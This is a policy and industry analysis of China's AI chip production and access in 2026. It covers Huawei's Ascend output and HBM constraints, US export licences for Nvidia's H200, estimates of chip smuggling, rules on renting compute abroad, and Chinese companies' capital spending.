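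For true HBM, Huawei needs CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a much smaller one. CXMT is good at making ordinary memory and has profited greatly from the worldwide shortage. It earned 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) on revenue of 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *CXMT's nine-month revenue surges over 700%* (2026). It has found HBM much harder to make. In October, people familiar with the company said that it would begin limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable. SK Hynix manages about 70%. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* adds that the new memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests.

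A company would not normally start production at such a low yield, especially if it could sell ordinary memory at record prices. CXMT's decision to go ahead shows how badly Chinese chip designers need HBM. CXMT has already sent samples to Alibaba's chip unit and to Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, and plans to expand in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders. A lack of money is unlikely to hold it back, since it raised 57.9 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July.

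The shortage has removed much of Huawei's price advantage. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At that price, the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory speed per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,500, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice the memory speed. Chinese customers pay the higher price because they can't easily buy B300s.

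### The gap with Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100e. It built the estimate up from the memory available for each kind of chip:

| Chip | Source of the memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
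| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as half an H100e and gives the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C. Nvidia, by the same estimate, will make 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the computing power of 23 million H100e. The gap has two parts:

volume: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 3.9  
performance per chip: 3.9 H100e ÷ 0.59 H100e ≈ 6.6  
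together: 3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei could therefore match Nvidia's number of chips and still produce less than a sixth of its computing power.

The total of 1.5 million is fairly well supported, as it agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), so 1.5 million is feasible if shipments sped up in the second half. The evidence for the smuggled part is much weaker, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. The total would also drop by about 80,000 H100e if every 950PR matched the card that CNews described. Despite these uncertainties, Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's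 ranges most favourable to Huawei, it would reach only 6% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's 950DT has about half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300 but only about a seventh of its arithmetic speed, so Chinese companies that use Ascends mainly for inference are less far behind than the 26-fold gap suggests. On the other hand, the American supply includes Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips.

### With Chinese memory only

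What could Huawei make once the foreign memory is gone? In 2026 CXMT and XMC can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs, or 120,000 H100e, which is almost 200 times less than Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides this gap into the amount of usable HBM and the amount of computing that each company gets out of a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the computing per gigabyte ≈ 200  
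2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the computing per gigabyte ≈ 100

The forecast for 2028 assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Huawei's output of chips using Chinese HBM would rise about eightfold in two years, to around 1 million H100e. Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million by then. Huawei would then be limited less by memory and more by the weakness of its processors.

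This case is harsher than it looks because it leaves out chips without HBM. Including the 950PRs, Huawei can already make about 500,000 H100e in 2026 with memory that Chinese firms could supply, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Its published plans include no further chips of this kind, but Huawei could change those plans. The new chips would have slow memory, which Patel and colleagues consider unsuitable for serving the leading language models at scale.

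Epoch AI's rougher estimate for 2030 uses optimistic assumptions. If China's memory makers processed 2 million wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM, Huawei might produce 12 million to 18 million H100e a year. Nvidia's output would still be about seven times as large, even if it had not grown since 2028.

Several assumptions could move these numbers:

- Epoch AI gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. Other Chinese designers want the same memory and may get more of it.
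- It treats CXMT's capacity figures as levels reached at the end of each year and allows five months from raw wafer to finished chip. These two choices alone make its estimate for 2026 four times lower. If CXMT expanded earlier in the year, Huawei could make several hundred thousand more chips.
- Smuggling could add a lot. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.
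- Nvidia's own plans may slip. Its Rubin Ultra could have anywhere from 192 gigabytes of memory to a terabyte, and its denser racks have reportedly moved to 2028.

CXMT's yield is probably the least certain part. Chinese engineers have improved quickly at making ordinary memory, and a rise in yield from 25% to 50% would double the usable memory from the same wafers, but that would close only a small part of a hundredfold gap.

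### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei has responded by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks so closely that they work almost like one machine, whereas Nvidia's standard unit has 72. Huawei had installed more than 300 of these systems by September 2025, according to CGTN (2025), and over 1,000 a year later, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips.

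When Huawei launched the SuperPoD, it said the system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next system and 15 times the memory, as TahawulTech (2025) reported. But it uses 114 times as many chips, 8,192 compared with Nvidia's 72, so each Ascend chip would have about a seventeenth of the computing power of a Rubin chip. The SuperPoD also fills 128 racks and takes up about 1,000 square metres.

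The distance between chips in the system also affects how fast they exchange data. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Nobody has built a network that does this for 8,000 chips, so Huawei uses layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Nearby chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links, where it may be delayed. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published the speed between distant chips.

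Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They consist of many smaller parts, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and computes less. The chips then exchange many short messages, for which low delay matters more than high bandwidth. If the software keeps most of this traffic local, a SuperPoD could be very good at inference. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in these large systems.

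But linking chips does not increase their number. McGuire told ChinaTalk that American officials had always assumed China could combine its chips without any loss, and that the question was how many racks it could fill. The 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 SuperPoDs.

Huawei's software is less mature than its hardware. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA and Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, which dates from 2018. Good software can matter more than a generation of chips. SemiAnalysis ran two inference programs on the same Nvidia rack, and one produced almost five times as many words per second as the other. CANN has made Ascends hard to work with, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave up an attempt to train a model on them even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C about 60% as good as an H100, although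 its specifications imply nearly 80%. If all Ascends fell equally short of their specifications, the real gap with Nvidia in 2026 would be about 34-fold.

CANN has a fair chance of improving. Developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Ascends, and they find and report faults, much as American laboratories did for CUDA. Huawei (2026) has published all of CANN's code and supports popular tools such as PyTorch, and the 950 can run programs written in a style closer to Nvidia's. DeepSeek has since optimised a newer model to run on Ascends. But Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, especially for training.

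### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much electricity a large site needs when it runs on weaker chips, in this case the Ascend 910B and 910C. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), based largely on satellite images, estimates that in November 2026 the site had 81,000 H100e of computing power, 170 megawatts of electricity for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The largest American site has about 14 times as much computing power.

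Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 1.45 for real H100s and 0.84 for Nvidia's newer GB200s. With GB200s, it could do the same computing on about 68 megawatts, or two and a half times as much on the electricity it uses now.

The cost per H100e is about $79,000, several times the price of an H100, but this figure is much less reliable. Epoch AI's cost comes to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch apparently calculated it from the estimated power rather than from Huawei's accounts. At September's prices, 100,000 910Cs would cost around $1.7 billion, and servers, networks, buildings and cooling would have to account for the rest of the $6.4 billion. Huawei also pays less for its own chips than its customers do, so the true cost may well be lower.

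Construction has not been especially fast. Huawei broke ground in October 2023, opened the first building in June 2025 and had three running by August 2026. A fourth should bring the site to 104,000 H100e around the end of the year. A fifth, due in early 2028, will use Ascend 950 chips and could add another 37,000 H100e but need as much as 135 megawatts. The new chips would then need even more electricity per H100e than the old ones, partly because H100e does not account for the 950DT's faster memory.

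### Cambricon and the smaller chipmakers

Other Chinese companies now sell many AI chips. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply a Chinese market of about 2 million chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these and Huawei 572,000, which leaves roughly 740,000 for everyone else. Many of those 740,000 are probably much weaker than Huawei's Ascend chips, so the count overstates their share of the computing power.

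Cambricon is the best known. Analysts at Guohai Securities, cited by Wallstreetcn (2026), expect its next chip, the 690, to perform more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 0.7 H100e, which would put it ahead of Huawei's 950. Cambricon's difficulty is selling enough chips. Its revenue doubled to 3.53 billion yuan in the third quarter, but investors had expected 6.26 billion. According to Bloomberg, cited by Lianhe Zaobao (2026), the company could not get enough manufacturing capacity or memory. Cambricon still expects at least 13.5 billion yuan in revenue for the year.

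Demand is also strong for China's other chip designers. Over a year, quarterly revenue rose by 367% at MetaX and by over 1,700% at Moore Threads, to about 1.5 billion yuan each. Hygon, a larger designer, took in 14.95 billion yuan in nine months, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX has diverted chips it had meant to keep to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Having many designers makes China less exposed to one company's mistakes. But they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory and for SMIC's best production lines, so a new design adds little to China's total output of AI chips until the supply of both grows.

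### Who expects China to catch up faster

McGuire's forecast was the most pessimistic about Huawei. In December 2025 he set out a scenario, meant to be generous, in which Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The total computing power of its chips would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster. He told ChinaTalk that to match Nvidia in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million chips and 11 million wafers, while TSMC processes 17 million wafers a year for all its customers.

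McGuire's forecast has held up well on the share but less well on the number of chips. The number he called generous for 2025 is now close to the usual estimate, and the figure of 1.5 million for 2026 is above his middle case of 1 million. He was also arguing against a decision to sell better Nvidia chips to China, and his argument was stronger if Huawei looked weak. He points out that Nvidia benefits if Huawei looks strong, because it wants permission to sell in China.

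Huawei promises in its roadmap to double the performance of its chips with each generation. In September 2026 it brought the first version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027, with the 970 to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the company admitted in the same presentation that supply cannot keep up with demand. Releasing a chip earlier is of limited use without memory to go with it. Better manufacturing processes will provide little of the doubling, since SMIC's next one is only about 20% denser. Huawei will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both make failures more expensive. Even if everything goes to plan, the 970 will come close to Nvidia's B200 four years after the B200 appeared.

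Those who expect faster progress mostly point to improvements beyond the individual chip. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley argues that packaging, rack design and optical networks are narrowing Huawei's disadvantage, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Huawei says it will soon be able to link 100,000 chips in a cluster. These methods can make better use of Huawei's chips and may help considerably with inference, but they do not relieve the chip shortage.

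Patel and colleagues make the more serious case, based on SMIC's capacity, which they expected to be 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Huawei is also building its own fabs. They calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports a plan to raise SMIC's advanced production to 100,000 wafers a month within two years. If these figures are roughly right, the gap in 2026 depends much more on memory than on lithography, and controls on HBM and the tools for making it matter more than anything else the United States and its allies now restrict. Patel and colleagues agree with the pessimists about the result for now. They expected that Huawei could make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without foreign memory. Huawei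 will pass that number mainly because of the 950PR and the remaining stockpile.

### China's own lithography machines

Lithography becomes the tighter limit later, as memory improves and processors fall further behind. Huawei coordinates a secret Chinese EUV programme in Shenzhen that employs former ASML engineers. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters report that the team finished a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. The official target for the first working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Chinese institutes are still well behind Zeiss in making EUV mirrors.

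In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. It delivers 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines use several hundred. Exposure time depends on the amount of light, so exposing a wafer with a 15-watt source would take well over ten times as long. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

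China's work on deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the kind that SMIC uses for repeated patterning, is less spectacular but may matter sooner. In July 2026 China began producing its own for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The new machines would not let SMIC print finer patterns than it does now. If they prove reliable in a factory, though, they could let it keep adding production lines even if the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling it such machines. Ahn has not yet heard of any mass production with an earlier Chinese deep ultraviolet machine that attracted attention a few years ago.

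Huawei also has a way to fit more transistors into a chip without finer printing. The technique, which it calls LogicFolding, stacks one layer of logic on another and joins them with dense copper contacts. Huawei hopes that by 2031 two layers of the 5-nanometre class will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Making the contacts is feasible because China is strong in packaging and can still import many of the tools.

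The first folded chips are phone processors because small dies are more likely to be free of defects. If 70% of phone dies are good, as assumed earlier, about half of all pairs would contain two good dies. For dies of 800 square millimetres, only 1% to 2% of pairs would, before counting any mistakes in joining them. Testing dies before stacking would help, but heat is harder to avoid, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own logic in 2028, on a process with much smaller transistors.

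## Nvidia's H200 and China's access to foreign chips

Huawei and its Chinese competitors can't make enough AI chips for China's developers, so the developers also use foreign ones. They can buy American chips under licence, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in other countries. The American government has tried to limit this access since 2022. In 2026, though, Beijing kept out most of the advanced chips that Washington was willing to let China buy.

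In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it tightened the limits to close loopholes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the rules, but in April 2025 the department restricted that chip too. It allowed sales again in the summer, and the White House arranged to take 15% of the revenue, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In October, Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* described customs teams searching for it at major Chinese ports.

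On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e), compared with about 0.15 for an H20.

### What the licences allow

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the decision into practice. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that handles export licences, used to presume that it would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Since 15 January it has reviewed applications case by case if the chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000.

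To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 or an H200:

8-bit numbers: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800  
16-bit numbers: 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Because the score multiplies the chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, a manufacturer can't lower the score by quoting the speed on longer numbers. The H200 is well under the limit. Nvidia's GB200, which does about two and a half times as much arithmetic, scores nearly 40,000, far over the limit.

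The exporter also has to show that the sale won't delay American customers' orders or use up factory capacity needed to fill them. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number American customers have received, so China could get 600,000 H200s only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million. The Chinese buyer has to screen its users, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

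An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from every shipment of H200s to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they pass through the United States on the way, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why Trump's fee became an import tax.

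### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Chinese companies also need Beijing's permission to import the chips. In January, Beijing let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). Nvidia had paused production during lengthy American security reviews, while Beijing hesitated over large imports. It restarted in March once it had licences and orders, Business Standard reported in *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*.

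Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described H200 deliveries as negligible in mid-July. Around then, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers for training models but should favour Chinese processors for inference, a division that suits the strengths of Huawei's Ascend chips. When the first deliveries came in August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

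By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 is 880,000 H100e, so the stockpile comes to:

600,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 68% of Huawei's yearly output

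The H200s that Beijing was holding back had as much computing power as Huawei makes in eight months, or Nvidia in about ten days. They would have added a third to the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated were inside China in April.

Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller trade, with $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. H100s sell for more than $20,000 each, so $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 120,000 of them. Financial Express (2026) adds that the figure covers all licensed products in the H200's generation, Hopper. Nvidia may have recorded the rest of the stockpile in earlier quarters or may still own it. Reuters' sources may also have overstated its size.

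On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She didn't explain why. Nvidia had little commercial reason to send more while so many chips were waiting in Hong Kong, but the politics had also changed. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They also suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

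Chinese companies still want the chips. At the end of October a mainland dealer was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with $37,500 for Huawei's 950DT. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special arrangement, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, those sales will be far larger than its H200 sales.

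### Smuggled chips

Smugglers avoid the licences. On the day Trump approved the H200, the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had allegedly tried to send at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that prosecutors accuse its members of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan".

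Other alleged schemes were much larger. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed most of its servers on to China. The evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The company denies wrongdoing.

Epoch AI added up the alleged chip diversions of 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the total. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but the total also leaves out undetected smuggling.

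To estimate the true total, Epoch AI built a simulation that draws each uncertain number at random many times and records the spread of the results. One part of it starts with the known cases, discounts the doubtful ones and divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Suppose that half of the alleged total, 141,000 H100e, really reached China. The answer then depends on the detection rate:

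| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million H100e |
| 25% | 560,000 H100e |
| 80% | 180,000 H100e |

Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible and uses 25% as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also applies its own discount to each case, and its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other part of the simulation covers the market inside China. Journalists have found dozens of dealers, some with a few chips and some with thousands. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by what each might sell in a year, roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Blending the two parts, Epoch AI estimates 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

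The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom, and ranges that wide would almost certainly overlap. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of about 450,000 also isn't independent of Epoch AI's market calculation, since both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Still, the indictments alone involve far too many chips for smuggling to be a minor problem.

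The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024–25 provides a better check, because it doesn't depend on the work of prosecutors or journalists. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that America has restricted, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Exporters in Malaysia have every reason to disguise where they are going. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the gap would correspond to:

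$3.2 billion ÷ $18,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e

That is plausible for a single route within a total of 660,000. But smugglers charge more than the manufacturer, so the same money may have bought fewer chips. Some of the gap may also come from legal goods that passed through a third country, because the two customs services can record them differently.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

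### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. BIS used to advise that the export rules didn't cover the cloud service itself, because the provider shipped nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rules did require a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In July Nvidia told operators in Asia that most of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*.

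This left Chinese companies plenty of room to rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimated in April that they were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s there. Renting also avoids the need for Beijing's import approval, because the chips never enter China.

BIS issued a rule against large rentals on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. As National Law Review (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives, or will give, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule applies equally to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. With an H100's TPP rounded to 16,000, the limit works out as:

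12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The rule's threshold is about 330 newer Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A cluster of 750 H100s draws roughly a megawatt before cooling. Running at 40% of its peak speed, it would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, about the size of many frontier runs in 2026. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and modest services without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model.

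Renting small amounts of compute at many sites wouldn't keep a developer under the limit for a single large training run, because BIS counts data centres that share work as one system. It could help with inference, since separate sites can serve users independently. But replacing a million H100e would take more than 1,300 sites, each with its own contract and its own supplier asking who the customer is.

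The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Europe starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the hardware, even if the current owner didn't import it. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule also applies to companies elsewhere that train models for Chinese ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, which could matter to ByteDance because TikTok recommends videos. But Katten notes that another passage seems to end the exception after 90 days.

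BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips, regardless of intended use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have an especially high risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need the licence if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American hyperscaler can keep building in Malaysia more easily than a local company can.

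Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so some rentals may continue. It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to regulate a foreign company's rental service. BIS had supported a bill to extend the law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January, but it hasn't become law.

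### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang's main argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will keep depending on them. He says a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and pushes them to improve. He repeated this to Congress in December, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). In January, the Commerce Department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, made the related claim that H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

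Opponents worry more about how much computing power China would gain. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that progress in AI depends on total computing power. He took the expected weakness of Huawei's next chip as evidence that the controls were working, The Straits Times reported in *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

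The two sides disagree partly about whether an H200 would replace a Huawei chip. In 2026 it mostly wouldn't, because Huawei can't meet demand and would probably sell all its chips anyway, so each H200 would add to China's total. Huang's argument is stronger on software. The improvements developers make to Huawei's tools during a ban would still help the company years later, when it might have enough memory to make many more chips.

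Too few H200s reached China to properly test either side's main prediction. Huang had also said in December 2025 that China wouldn't accept deliberately weakened chips and that America should offer competitive ones. He was right about the H20, but Beijing also turned away most of the H200s, which Nvidia hadn't weakened. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, attributes Beijing's calm about the controls to its growing confidence in Chinese chips. The Chinese government seems willing to give up a lot of computing power to avoid the dependence that Huang describes.

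Moolenaar was right about Huawei's next processor, although Huawei now makes more chips. His warning about the compute gap remains plausible because the chips still in Hong Kong would add so much to China's supply. Beijing could still let them in, even though Nvidia has decided to stop shipping more.

The financial argument for selling to China looks weak for now. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Nvidia also had other uses for the parts, since the 600,000 H200s contain about 85 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for some 290,000 B300s. Chinese orders would matter more to Nvidia if the memory shortage ended or demand elsewhere fell.

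Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* lists bills that would let Congress block licences for advanced chips and would require location tracking in the chips. Tracking would make it harder for a shipment to disappear from a data centre in Malaysia, while limiting licences would not address smuggling. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and leading Republicans also favour tighter limits.

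### Beijing's threat and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the rental rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. In August it had retaliated against other American restrictions by tightening controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and blacklisting several American organisations, Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reported.

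Minerals would be a more powerful weapon. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some semiconductors require. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to chip controls, then suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. The suspension was about to expire when the rental rule appeared. On 24 November Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exporters still need Chinese licences and that sales to the American military remain illegal. By late November Beijing had not acted on its threat over the rental rule.

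Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. They announced no agreement on chips, and China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, suggests that Beijing showed restraint because Chinese officials blame the new controls on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of preventing more.

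Trump told Fox News that week that America might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. On 25 November his administration announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. The trade truce expires on 10 January, more than five weeks before data centres must either hold a licence for their large rentals to Chinese companies or stop them.

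## Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent: finance and electricity in China

Chinese companies would buy more advanced chips if Washington and Beijing let them, but they also have much less money to spend than their American competitors. The largest Chinese buyers are ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, the online retailer Alibaba, which also has a large cloud business, and Tencent, which runs WeChat and sells video games. The search company Baidu spends less. These are the latest figures for their capex, at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar:

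| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About $25 billion | Up to $70 billion, under discussion in May |
| Alibaba | 126 billion yuan ($19 billion) in the year to March 2026 | About 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) from April to September |
| Tencent | 79 billion yuan ($12 billion) | 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) from January to September |
| Baidu | No comparable figure | About 40 billion yuan ($6 billion) expected |
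| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | About $406 billion | $720–740 billion |

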